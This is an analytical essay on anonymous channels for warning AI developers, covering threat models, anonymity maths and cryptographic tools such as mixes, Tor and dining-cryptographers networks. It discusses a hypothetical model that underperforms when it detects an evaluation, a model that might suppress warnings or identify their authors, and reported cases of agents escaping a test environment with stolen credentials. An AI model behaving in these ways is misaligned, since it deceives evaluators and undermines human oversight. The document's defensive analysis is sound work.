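# Anonymous channels for advising the developers of a dangerous early-stage AI

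## The advisers, the developers and the possible attackers

An anonymous advice channel lets people send safety information or recommendations to the developers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system without revealing who they are. These advisers can be employees or outsiders. The developers, in this setting, are the few people who can change, pause or release the system. An early-stage AI is one that is already powerful or dangerous but that its developers can still change. Such a channel is needed when a small group controls a system that is already dangerous, and people who could help make it safer stay silent because they might face retaliation. Retaliation is harm done to a person for giving advice or a warning, and it ranges from dismissal to violence.

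Suppose eight executives at an AI company decide what happens to an unreleased model. One of the 400 staff below them, a researcher, has evidence that the model is hiding a dangerous ability. The model breaks into a computer network when the task looks like ordinary work, but fails when the same task looks like an exam. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the two versions of the task differ in small ways that might explain the gap. The release is five weeks away. The researcher wants the executives to repeat the test with better controls and to hold the release until they have an answer. Thirty of the staff saw the test. Six attended a meeting about it, and two of those six, including the researcher, had already objected to the release.

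### Advice before release

Five weeks before release, the eight can still retrain the model, restrict what it may do, or shelve it. After release they lose much of that freedom, because customers come to depend on the model, and if outsiders obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

The systems themselves may also become harder to correct. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, considers companies on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He worries most about faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He argues that a single fault of this kind can be catastrophic once systems surpass people and have wide permissions. A model that fails only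 when it seems to be under evaluation could be an early example.

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier ability three to nine months after it first exists. For AGI, he expects that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know about it before the announcement. Advice is therefore most valuable during this period, when the fewest people could have sent it.

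Advising also differs from reporting a crime. Whistleblowing usually means that members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who can act on them, and legal protection tends to follow that pattern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct, fraud or other wrongdoing. The researcher may have no wrongdoing to report, since nobody has lied and perhaps no statute covers a model that only the company uses. The advice succeeds if the eight change their plan, whether or not anyone is held responsible for the old one. An accusation often needs a witness whom investigators can question, whereas the eight can check much safety advice by running the test again.

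US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that such a danger may be difficult to prove for AI, where experts disagree about the size and timing of the risks. One proposal would instead protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A researcher with one suggestive test result could plausibly meet this standard but not the existing one.

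### Knowledge in the wrong place

Employees bring facts about a particular system, while outsiders more often bring a method that the developers may lack. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, argue that the team with the best theory of AI safety is unlikely to be the team that builds the first advanced AI, unless it belongs to an international collaboration. Safety researchers should therefore try to persuade other teams to adopt the best theory available, which protects the world only if they can reach every significant developer.

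The argument includes no calculation, but a rough one is possible. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues attributed most AI research to around ten companies. If skill at safety were unrelated to skill at building AI, the eventual winner would have the best safety theory about one time in ten at most. That is probably too pessimistic, because strong laboratories attract people who are good at both, and the same paper describes a concentrated effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project, that might solve both problems together. Even if the chance were one in two, the best theory would have to reach the winner from elsewhere half the time. The routes the paper lists are open ones, such as public recommendations, training for AI researchers and safety tools sold with customer support. They suit an adviser who has nothing to fear and knows whom to approach.

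Secrecy closes many of those routes. Kokotajlo foresees a project in which a few dozen people are responsible for finding out whether the latest systems are trustworthy, and a similarly tiny group of company leaders and selected US officials decides which of their concerns to take seriously. The officials hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak. He thinks rival states will probably learn what is going on anyway, and notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

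Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their safety arguments, open their internal models to at least ten thousand outside researchers under monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior vetting. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, but admits that some bad actors would learn things sooner and that he is not confident in the policy. An anonymous channel is more modest and could operate inside a project that stays secret, but an outsider who has never heard of the model could send only general advice.

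### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees asked for a channel of roughly this kind on June 4, 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) called on AI companies to set up "a verifiably anonymous process" through which present and past staff could take their worries about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent body that knows the field. It also called on companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. It asked them to support a culture of open criticism, so long as trade secrets stay protected, and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

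In their last demand, the signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before going public, but said that until then employees should remain free to go public. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. TIME quoted their pro bono lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, calling employees "an important line of safety defense".

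Thirteen people signed. Four of the five who still worked at a frontier company withheld their names, as did two of the eight who had left. All four of the current employees who did so were at OpenAI. The numbers are tiny, but the difference is what one would expect if people with a job to lose had more to fear.

The signatories asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process but did not describe a mechanism. The natural reading is that an employee should be able to check the protection without taking the company's word for it. An ordinary company hotline does not allow this. Microsoft's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, lets employees raise concerns through existing channels, with protection from retaliation and "the option for anonymity". An employee cannot tell from this policy what the company's servers record. The letter also leaves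 a gap, since its anonymous process serves only current and former employees.

### Three kinds of attacker

Privacy engineers call anyone who works against a protection an attacker. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) uses the word without moral judgement, allowing that an attacker's actions may be legal and even highly ethical. An adviser to the developers of a dangerous AI has three kinds of attacker to consider.

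Most of the eight developers probably wish the researcher no harm. They want to keep the release date, prevent leaks to competitors and know whom they can trust, and any of these is reason enough to look for the author of an unsigned message. They are also well placed to look, because they control the company's network, mail and document logs and remember who argued what. OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds news stories about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, and that finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* takes this from a story in The Information, which cited one person, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. The same search would work on a piece of advice. An adviser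 who is discovered might then lose their job. Three safety researchers say this happened to them at OpenAI in October 2026, and the company denies it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The AI system is a less familiar attacker. It is a danger if training has left it with a tendency to act against attempts to change it, whether or not that tendency amounts to wanting something. Such a system might act against a message urging the eight to retrain it, and against the message's author. What the system can see depends on what the company has connected it to. The Decoder reports that OpenAI engineers have presented an internal agent with access to Slack messages and Google Docs. If the researcher's company uses the suspect model in a similar role, the model may process the advice before any of the eight reads it, and could suppress it,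 soften it in a summary or work out who wrote it.

Some evidence supports taking this possibility seriously. Anthropic gave its Claude model control of an email account at a fictional company, and in its wider experiments, models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to behave like a hostile insider. In its account, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic added that it knew of no such case in real use at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. In July 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had broken out of a test environment and used stolen login details to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI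 development, in search of information for a task. The agents were not targeting an adviser, but an adviser cannot assume that a system sees only the accounts its developers gave it.

Third parties include rival states, criminals and intelligence services. Turchin and colleagues warn that merely intending to build an AI that would block all others may attract foreign and domestic secret services. These outsiders may want the model or the advice, which in the running example describes a break-in ability and reveals that the company does not control it. They could threaten or bribe the researcher for more, or send false advice to slow a competitor down. They can see internet traffic but little of what happens inside the company, unless they have a source in the building or have copied the mail archive. Then they see much of what the developers see.

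### Anonymity and its neighbours

An adviser is anonymous if nobody, including the recipient and the operator of the channel, can tell who sent the message. Confidentiality is weaker, because someone knows who the sender is and has promised not to tell. A lawyer who passes on the researcher's warning and keeps the name in a locked drawer provides confidentiality, but a court order, a burglary or the lawyer's decision to talk can end it. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) uses "identity confidentiality" for the case in which only the recipient can identify the sender. This does not protect an adviser who has reason to fear the recipient.

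Pseudonymity means that messages can be linked to one another under a lasting name, but not to a person. It lets the researcher answer questions and build a record of being right, but clues to the researcher's identity accumulate. If one message shows that the writer saw the test, and another shows knowledge of a budget that only 20 people have read, the attackers only need to consider people who saw the test and read the budget, perhaps three people. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise that a pseudonym gives better protection when its holder uses it less often and in fewer settings.

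Metadata are the facts about a message other than its content, such as when it was sent, its size, the device used and the network address. Encryption hides the content from people who intercept the message but leaves many of these facts visible. An attacker who knows that the message arrived at 21:15, and that one laptop in the company connected to an anonymity service at 21:14, can probably work out who sent it without reading it.

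Accountability is the ability to make a sender answer for false, malicious or repeated messages. Signed advice provides this almost automatically. An anonymous channel that protects the researcher equally protects a prankster or a foreign agent who wants the release delayed.

### Counting the suspects

The anonymity set is the group of people who could have sent the message, given what the attacker knows, so its size depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service that knows only that the warning came from inside the company has 400 people to consider. The eight executives know who saw what, so they can narrow the set much further.

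We assume here that the transmission is perfect, so nobody has intercepted anything, no log exists, and the eight have only the text. The table shows how much each additional detail narrows the set, assuming everyone left in it is equally likely. The last column gives the uncertainty in bits, log₂ N for a set of N people, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions an attacker would still have to ask.

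| What the text gives away | Possible senders | Chance that a random guess is right | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender works at the company | 400 | 0.25% | 8.6 bits |
| The sender knows the test result | 30 | 3.3% | 4.9 bits |
| The sender knows what someone said at the meeting | 6 | 17% | 2.6 bits |
| The sender repeats an objection from before the meeting | 2 | 50% | 1.0 bit |

Three sentences of ordinary detail have narrowed the possible writers from 400 people to two, the researcher and a colleague who made the same objection but wrote nothing, and both are equally suspect. Better encryption would not have helped. Pfitzmann and Hansen state that their definitions of anonymity assume an attacker who learns nothing about the sender from the content, and they note that content cannot be hidden from the recipient. That assumption is tolerable in most uses of anonymous communication,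 but it fails here because the recipients are among the attackers. Style can also identify the writer, now that AI systems can compare an unsigned text with everything the staff have written.

Suspicion rarely falls evenly. Suppose the message mentions only the test, which leaves 30 possible senders, and the eight put a 35% chance on each of the two known objectors and spread the other 30% over the remaining 28 people. The usual measure for uneven odds is Shannon's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each person's probability of being the sender. Here it is about 3.0 bits, as much uncertainty as among eight equally likely people. If the set grows to all 400 people and the same 30% is spread over 398 of them, the entropy rises to about 4.2 bits, equivalent to 18 equally likely people, but each objector still stands at 35%. Pfitzmann and Hansen likewise note that a larger crowd may change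 nothing for "likely suspects". Extra people help the researcher only if the eight believe that those people could have written the message and might have wanted to.

Attackers do not normally forget what they have learned, so the set of possible senders for a given message can shrink over time but not grow. If a hundred new employees join next month, they will not make it harder to identify who sent a warning today.

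The researcher can still choose what to write. Leaving out the earlier objection and the meeting brings the set of possible authors back to 30. Leaving out the test result as well could bring it back to 400, but then the eight receive only an unsupported claim that their model is hiding something. A recommendation such as "Repeat the network test with prompts that look like ordinary work" may be better than either option. It reveals less about its author than the test result does, because a thoughtful colleague who never saw the test might have suggested it, and it lets the eight produce the evidence themselves. But a suggestion that matches the hidden ability too closely will still narrow the possible authors to the 30, and the eight have to decide whether an unsigned sentence justifies delaying the release.

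## Theory: acting on warnings that cannot be checked

The eight executives need to know whether an unsigned warning is true, but acting on it can help anyone who wants to punish its author find out who sent it. The more closely the executives' actions follow the warnings, the more those actions reveal about who wrote the warnings.

### Whether to believe the warning

Suppose that before a warning arrives, the eight think there is a 5% chance that their model is hiding a dangerous ability. Repeating the network test with better controls would cost a tenth of what it would save if the danger were real, so the check is worth running if they put the chance above 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief from evidence, multiplies the old odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is when the danger is real than when it is not. A chance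 of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If the ratio is 4, the new odds are 4 to 19, which is a chance of 4/23, or about 17%. This is above 10%, so the eight run the check.

A ratio of 4 could arise if staff would send a warning 40% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, since honest people sometimes misread tests. Suppose the channel is opened to everyone, and there is a one-in-three chance that a saboteur, perhaps a competitor who wants the release delayed, sends a warning whether or not the danger is real. At least one warning now arrives 60% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it is not. The ratio drops to 1.5, belief reaches only about 7%, and the eight do nothing, although the honest staff behave as before. The break-even ratio is about 2.1, and a saboteur with a 15% chance of writing is enough to bring the ratio below that.

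A second warning helps if it comes from a different person. Two independent warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise belief to almost 11%, just enough to justify the check, but one saboteur could send two warnings that only appear independent. Proofs of membership, which show that a sender belongs to the company without revealing who they are, would keep out the competitor but not a hostile insider.

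Marsili (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt in *How online misinformation works*. People mostly tell the truth because a falsehood can damage their reputation, Marsili argues, and anonymous sources are one of the features of online life that change this incentive. A confident statement normally persuades more than a hedged one and puts more of the speaker's reputation at risk. An anonymous writer risks no reputation by sounding certain, so the eight should give little weight to how confident the message sounds. Goldberg (2013) likewise holds that when the writer and the reader both know a claim is anonymous, they may expect less of each other.

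Requiring people to sign their warnings is not clearly an improvement. Frost-Arnold (2014) argues in *Trustworthiness and truth* that holding internet users accountable can suppress true information and make errors harder to detect. In the example, suppose a signature requirement shuts out every saboteur but also frightens off nine in ten of the honest staff who would have written. The ratio is still 4, so the eight believe any warning they get, but when the danger is real, a warning reaches them 4% of the time instead of 40%. There is some evidence for both sides of this trade-off. On a French business school's crowdsourcing platform, Mickeler, Zunino and Kretschmer found that anonymity brought in more feedback, but the feedback was less constructive and was used less often.

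The 10% threshold can also change. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models hospital managers in Britain's National Health Service who receive staff reports that may be genuine or vexatious. A manager investigates if the cost is less than the sum of the expected benefit of confirming a genuine report, the future harm avoided, and the expected penalty if an ignored concern later comes to light. The expected penalty is small when exposure is unlikely or when the manager expects to have left by then. Executives who think an ignored warning will eventually be exposed should therefore be willing to check warnings they consider less likely to be true.

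Ercole's managers also look at how many colleagues support the report. Colleagues who give evidence expose their own conduct to scrutiny, so they may stay silent about a report they privately believe. Protecting the reporter's job doesn't remove that risk, and in the model it can increase reporting without increasing the rate at which managers accept reports. The model assumes a large group of colleagues, whose rate of support is a fairly smooth measure of how serious the problem is. Only five other people attended the researcher's meeting, so one person's silence moves the rate by 20 percentage points, and the executives can easily see who spoke. But the eight can rerun the test without anyone's testimony.

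Having more potential accusers does not necessarily make accusations more credible. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) studies a person who might abuse several others and would face a heavy punishment if convicted. Abusing one victim makes abusing another less attractive, so the potential accusers' private information is negatively correlated. Yet each is more willing to report if the others do. Reports can then become almost uninformative, and one remedy is a lighter punishment. This problem seems less serious for safety advice, because the thirty people who saw the network test all saw the same result, and the researcher is asking for another test rather than a conviction.

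### What a response reveals

If the eight believe the warning and order an inspection, the inspection is evidence about who wrote to them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this problem as a game between a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who can report the misbehaviour to the principal. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. In the running example, the principal could be a safety committee, the agent the head of the team that built the model, and the monitor the researcher.

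When the committee inspects only after a report, the team head can threaten to end the researcher's career if there is an inspection. The team head would know from any inspection that the researcher had reported. If the researcher stays silent, there is no inspection, and the team head does not have to carry out the threat. The researcher therefore stays silent, and the committee receives no warnings, even if it meant to act on every one.

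Suppose the committee also inspects with probability g when it has received no report. If the team head punishes the researcher after every inspection, a silent researcher is punished with probability g, so writing adds only 1 − g to the risk. The threat also becomes less attractive to the team head, who must either punish people who kept quiet or let some inspections pass without punishment. This deliberate randomness, which economists call garbling, ensures that no single report or response proves that a given person spoke. The best policy may therefore include some inspections that no report has prompted, because researchers may otherwise send no reports.

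The attacker can also use Bayes' rule. Let r be the chance, before any inspection, that the suspect reported, and assume that every report leads to an inspection. After an inspection, the attacker's belief that the suspect reported is r/(r + (1 − r)g). The table uses r = 0.5, which might fit one of the two people who had already objected to the release.

| Chance of an inspection without a report (g) | Attacker's belief after an inspection | Inspections per 100 releases that nobody warned about |
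|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 |

The protection is modest unless g is large. To deter a team head who would punish only when at least 75% sure, g has to exceed one third. Most of the extra inspections find nothing. With a 5% chance of danger and a break-even point of 10%, each provides on average about half the benefit needed to justify it, so setting g at 0.2 wastes the equivalent of about ten inspections per hundred quiet releases.

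The committee could also make inspections less revealing by ignoring some reports, but this would do little to protect the researcher. If it inspected after only 80% of reports, with g still at 0.2, the attacker's belief that the researcher wrote would fall from 83% to 80%, and one warning in five would go unanswered. A second plausible author would protect the researcher much more. If the other objector would also have written with probability 0.5, independently of the researcher, an inspection would leave the attacker only 67% sure that the researcher wrote, even when g is zero. But the attacker would suspect the other objector equally, and a ruthless attacker could punish both.

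Random inspections also require commitment. When no report has come in, an inspection takes more resources than the committee can expect it to save, so the committee has a reason to skip it. Once the team head suspects that the committee skips inspections, the protection disappears. Somebody outside the committee could draw the schedule in advance, but at a company with two or three major releases a year, staff would have few chances to see that the schedule is followed.

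A more basic difficulty is that some of the eight executives who read the warning may also want to punish its author, whereas Chassang and Padró i Miquel treat the principal and the agent as separate parties. These executives know that somebody wrote, whether or not an inspection follows. Garbling the response protects the researcher only from those who see the response but not the message, such as the team head, a foreign intelligence service without access to the mailbox, or the model itself if it can read the test schedule. Protecting the researcher from the eight in the same way would require an outside party to receive the messages and order the inspections.

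Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, calculate what such an outside party could achieve. Their auditor receives reports about several targets, which can be companies, teams or safety processes, and chooses one to audit at each step. The attacker is the audited organisation, which knows the auditor's method and nearly everything that happens inside the organisation, and sees the whole sequence of audits. Richter and Kusner set a limit, δ, on what the audits may reveal. For any rule the attacker uses to decide whether somebody filed a particular report, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ, so the attacker's chance of guessing correctly improves by no more than δ/2.

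The simplest method is to audit a random target some of the time and the most-reported target otherwise. Richter and Kusner prove that at a given δ this cannot beat purely random auditing by more than δ. With ten targets, random choice misses the most-reported one 90% of the time, and at δ = 0.1 the simple method still misses it at least 80% of the time. Richter and Kusner instead propose adding random noise to a running count of reports about each target and auditing the target with the highest noisy count. As reports accumulate against one target, its lead outgrows the noise.

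For a small group, this may never happen. By Richter and Kusner's formula, a single choice between two targets at δ = 0.1 is wrong 43% of the time if one target leads by one report, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The error rate falls to 19% with a lead of five and 4% with a lead of ten. A regulator who oversees many companies might see a lead of ten, but it is hard to imagine the thirty people who saw the network test filing enough reports to produce one in five weeks.

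Their guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of reports one person files, and it does not cover audits whose scope is too narrow. For example, an order to repeat the network test with prompts that look like ordinary work would reveal a lot about the report behind it, even if the auditor seemed to choose at random. The adviser also has to trust the auditor. Without that trust, the adviser would need randomness in the reports themselves, for instance through a channel that deliberately records some complaints nobody made. Economists have tried this in a field trial with garment workers.

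### Advisers who protect a reputation

An adviser may hold back even when nobody is threatening them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an honest adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker. The decision maker suspects that the adviser may be biased towards one recommendation, much as the eight might suspect some safety staff of objecting to every release. Biased advisers raise the alarm more often than honest ones, so raising it lowers an adviser's standing even if the alarm proves correct. An honest adviser who wants the eight to listen next time therefore has a reason to stay quiet now. Morris proves that if the adviser cares enough about being listened to later, the advice conveys no information.

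In the last round of Morris's game, advisers have no future reputation to protect, so honest advisers report what they have seen and biased ones always raise the alarm. A sender whose messages nobody can attribute or link to each other never has a reputation to protect. Anonymity therefore lets honest advisers be frank again, but it leaves the eight to guess at the sender's motives. If honest advisers are right 80% of the time, an alarm from an adviser known to be honest has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the adviser is as likely to be biased as honest, the ratio is 1.5. The eight would run the check only if they thought the adviser at least 75% likely to be honest.

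In Morris's model, concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and lets the decision maker learn whom to trust. Anonymity gives up both benefits, and whether the gain in frankness is worth the loss depends on the size of each. A lasting pseudonym would restore some of both benefits, but the sender would again have a reputation to protect and so some reason to shade the advice. In a small group, anonymity may not even make advisers frank, because if the eight have narrowed the possible authors to the two objectors, an alarm damages the standing of both.

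Senior people may be the most reluctant to speak. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who can recommend a safe option or a risky one. Recommending the safe option leaves the expert's reputation unchanged, while the risky option succeeds or fails publicly if the principal adopts it. Without a bonus for success, the expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is above F/(S + F), where S is the reputation gained from a success and F the reputation lost from a failure. A junior expert for whom S and F are equal needs a 50% chance. A senior expert who would lose three times as much as they would gain needs 75%. The threshold rises with reputation only if the extra loss from a failure outweighs any extra gain from a success, which may not always be true.

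Calling for a second test is like the risky option if the test will show whether the adviser was right and nobody notices advisers who kept quiet. The comparison is weaker if a disaster after release would also ruin those who kept quiet. Anonymity removes both S and F, so the senior expert has no reputational reason to wait for stronger evidence. It also removes the influence of a senior name, which matters because the principal in this model is more likely to follow risky advice from a respected expert. The model's expert cares only about reputation and bonuses, so an anonymous expert would have no reason to speak. Real advisers often care about the danger itself, but the model leaves this out.

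Another option is to publish the experts' names and hide only their conflicts of interest. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, study a panel of named experts, each with a tie that favours one conclusion. After the experts have filed their reports, an auditor can publish every expert's tie, publish none, or publish only how many experts lean each way. Outsiders learn as much about the question before the panel from the count as from the full list. The count also gives experts a stronger reason to follow evidence against their own ties. In a very large panel where almost nobody does so, the reputational reward for doing so is four times as large under secrecy as under full disclosure, and five times as large under the count. The reward is smallest under full disclosure because observers who know an expert's tie expect a biased report and excuse it.

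This probably would not work among the eight executives. The ratio is a limit for large panels, and the method fails if people can work out who leans which way, as eight close colleagues usually can. It might suit an outside panel that reviews the model before release, if the panel is large enough and its members' ties are not already known. It would not protect the researcher from retaliation, because every report carries its author's name.

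### Publishing the advice

Instead of using a special channel, an adviser can publish the advice for everyone, as Turchin and colleagues suggest for safety research. An outsider with general advice can often do this under their own name. Publication can also protect employees of the company. If a well-known public list recommends testing models with prompts that look like ordinary work, the eight might run such a test whether or not an employee has written to them, which has the same effect as raising g.

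The drawback is that hostile readers see the advice too. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that advises a defender and an attacker without being able to tell them apart. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and both sides have limited computing power. They prove that if the public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his. Anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can see which attacks do best against it. Finding the right mix of those attacks only requires solving a set of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is easier than solving the game from scratch.

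The proof would apply equally to a human adviser if everyone could read and interpret the advice without a secret key and it always told the defender enough to find the best strategy, but few human advisers are that helpful. A suggestion to repeat one test does not solve the company's whole security problem, so the theorem does not settle whether publishing the suggestion would help the eight more than their enemies. Real conflicts are also rarely zero-sum. For example, a rival state that hopes to steal the model could still suffer if the model caused a disaster. The result may be most relevant when the hostile reader is the model itself, since a published account of how testers disguise tests as ordinary work could help the model recognise them.

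Private delivery avoids the problem, and Mattsson and colleagues mention encrypting the advice so that only the defender can read it. Publishing selectively can also work. One of their examples has four equally likely situations. In two of them the defender has a move that wins whatever the attacker does, and in the other two the attacker has a winning move. If the true situation is always published, the defender wins half the time, no better than if nothing is published. Publishing it only when it favours the defender raises this to three quarters. Advice to keep the model's weights on machines without a network connection may be suitable for publishing, since an attacker gains little from reading it, but a description of an unrepaired flaw is not.

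Selective publication can backfire when attackers know to expect it. In another example, the defender is either strong or weak, and an attacker who cannot tell which makes only a minor attack. A well-meaning adviser who can prove the defender's strength will do so whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. A company that published its reassuring test results and withheld the worrying ones could have the same problem, because outsiders would learn to read a missing result as a bad one.

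## Cryptographic methods for sending anonymous messages

Encrypting the warning leaves its metadata visible, so the researcher also needs a method that hides who sent it. The eight executives want to know that the sender works closely enough with the model to be worth hearing, so the researcher needs a method of proving this without giving a name. Most of these methods use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a person's public key but only that person's private key can decrypt it.

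### Mixes and onion routing

A mix, which David Chaum proposed in 1981, is a server that hides the link between the messages it receives and the messages it sends. It collects a batch of encrypted messages of equal length, removes a layer of encryption from each, shuffles them and sends them on. To avoid relying on one operator, the researcher can wrap the warning in three layers of encryption and send it through three mixes in turn. Nobody can follow the warning from end to end as long as at least one of the three operators keeps the shuffle secret.

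The protection also depends on who sent the other messages in the batch. If an attacker supplies 99 of 100 messages and recognises them as they come out, the remaining one must be the researcher's. Batches also take time to fill, so Chaum (1988), in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, thought mixes suited mail-like systems with periodic deliveries of many messages each.

Onion routing uses the same layers but does not wait for a batch. Tor, the best-known system, usually passes web traffic through three relays, most of them run by volunteers. The first relay sees the user's address and the last sees the destination, but neither sees both. Because Tor adds little delay, someone who can watch both ends can link them by matching the timing and volume of the traffic. Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma* notes that researchers have demonstrated various such attacks, and that attackers have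 succeeded against Tor in practice. This makes Tor risky on the office network, which the employer can watch. Using it at home on a personal device hides the sending end from the company, though perhaps not from an intelligence service.

### Dining-cryptographers networks

Chaum's 1988 paper describes three cryptographers at a restaurant who learn that somebody has arranged to pay for their dinner anonymously. They want to find out whether one of them is paying or the US National Security Agency is, without identifying the payer if it is one of them. Each pair tosses a coin that the third person cannot see.

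In this example, the cryptographers are A, B and C, and each coin shows 1 or 0. A and B's shared coin shows 1, B and C's shows 0, and A and C's shows 1. Each person adds up the two coins they can see and announces 0 if the sum is even or 1 if it is odd. Anyone who wants to send a 1 announces the opposite.

| Person | Coins this person sees | Announcement if nobody sends | Announcement if B sends a 1 |
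|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB = 1, AC = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | AB = 1, BC = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | BC = 0, AC = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Combined | | 0 | 1 |

The announcements add up to 0 under the same odd-or-even rule when nobody sends, because each coin counts towards two announcements and cancels out. When B flips an announcement, the total becomes 1, and everyone learns that somebody sent a 1.

A cannot tell whether B or C flipped their announcement. A hears B announce 0 and C announce 1, and knows the result of every coin except BC. If BC shows 0, B must have flipped, and if BC shows 1, C must have. The coin is fair, so the two are equally likely. To send a longer message, the group repeats the procedure once per bit, and the sender flips wherever the message has a 1. Two people who flip in the same round cancel each other out, so a sender who notices a collision waits a random number of rounds and tries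 again.

Chaum proves that the same holds in larger groups. People who pool their coins learn only whether an odd or even number of the others flipped, as long as secret coins still link those others in a chain. If the coins are truly random, this holds no matter how much computing power anyone has. In practice, software would probably generate a long string of coins from a short shared key, and the guarantee would then depend on the security of that software.

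With three people, A and C can expose B by sharing what they know. If every pair of the thirty staff who saw the network test shared coins, 28 of them could collude to narrow the sender to the other two, but could not tell which of the two it was. The guarantee also assumes that everyone hears the same announcements. In *Unconditional Sender and Recipient Untraceability in spite of Active Attacks*, Waidner (1989) points out that no algorithm can unconditionally guarantee that they do, and proposes a version in which transmission stops if the announcements differ.

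The participants can also undo the anonymity together. Chaum suggests that after a threatening message, a court might order everyone to reveal their coins for that round, which would identify the sender. The eight could give their staff the same order, and anyone who refused would look guilty. Software could prevent this by deleting the coins after each round, but then a real threat couldn't be traced either.

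### Jamming, and how Dissent traces it

Suppose C also flips in the round when B sends a 1. The announcements are then 0, 0 and 0, which combine to 0, so B's message is lost. A cannot tell that C interfered, for the same reason that A cannot tell that B was sending. Any participant can jam the network indefinitely without being identified by flipping at random in every round. An employee who wanted the release to go ahead could block everyone's messages this way.

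Chaum proposes setting traps for jammers. Members reserve slots for their messages, and some fill a slot with random text after publishing an encrypted copy of it. If someone jams that slot, its owner reveals the key to the encrypted copy, and everybody reveals their coins for one damaged bit. This exposes no real sender, because the slot held no real message. Either the jammer's announcement does not match the coins, or the jammer lies about a coin and contradicts the person who shares it. Each dispute removes a participant or a shared coin from the network, so a jammer eventually has nobody left to share coins with.

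*Accountable Anonymous Group Messaging* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford, 2010) describes a system called Dissent that traces disrupters more directly. Each member encrypts a message in an inner and an outer set of layers, with one layer per member in each set. The list of encrypted messages then passes from member to member, and each removes one outer layer and shuffles the list. At the end, every member checks that their own message is still there, encrypted in its inner layers, and announces "go" or "no-go". If everyone announces "go", the members publish the inner keys and all the messages become readable. If anyone announces "no-go", the members destroy the inner keys, so the messages stay encrypted, and reveal how they did the outer encryption, which shows who altered the list.

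Shuffling is slow for large files, so Dissent shuffles only short instructions. These specify the random-looking data each member should transmit in a dining-cryptographers round and include a digital fingerprint of that data. If a member transmits anything else, the fingerprint won't match, and the sender can use another shuffle to accuse that member anonymously.

Dissent gives every member exactly one message per run, and members with nothing to say submit an empty one. One saboteur so cannot pose as five worried colleagues, which matters if the eight treat a second warning as independent evidence. The guarantee assumes a closed group with a known list of members, because an expelled member who could rejoin under a new name could start jamming again. In tests over a simulated wide-area network, sending one megabyte took less than a minute in a group of four, four minutes in a group of 20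 and 14 minutes in a group of 40, delays that a group of 30 could easily accept.

Disruption is a bigger problem in larger groups. *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict* (2012) reports that tracing one disrupter in a 1,000-member Dissent group takes over an hour, during which no messages get through. Ten infiltrators taking turns could block all messages for ten hours. In Verdict, the system the paper introduces, members prove that their data are well formed before the group combines them. It handles 1,000 users with a delay of about ten seconds.

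The harder problem at a company is probably getting people to join. All thirty would have to run the software, and the researcher could not propose it the week after the network test without attracting attention. Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford also warn against starting a run because a member wants to send a message, so the company would need to schedule runs every day, even though on many days every message would be empty.

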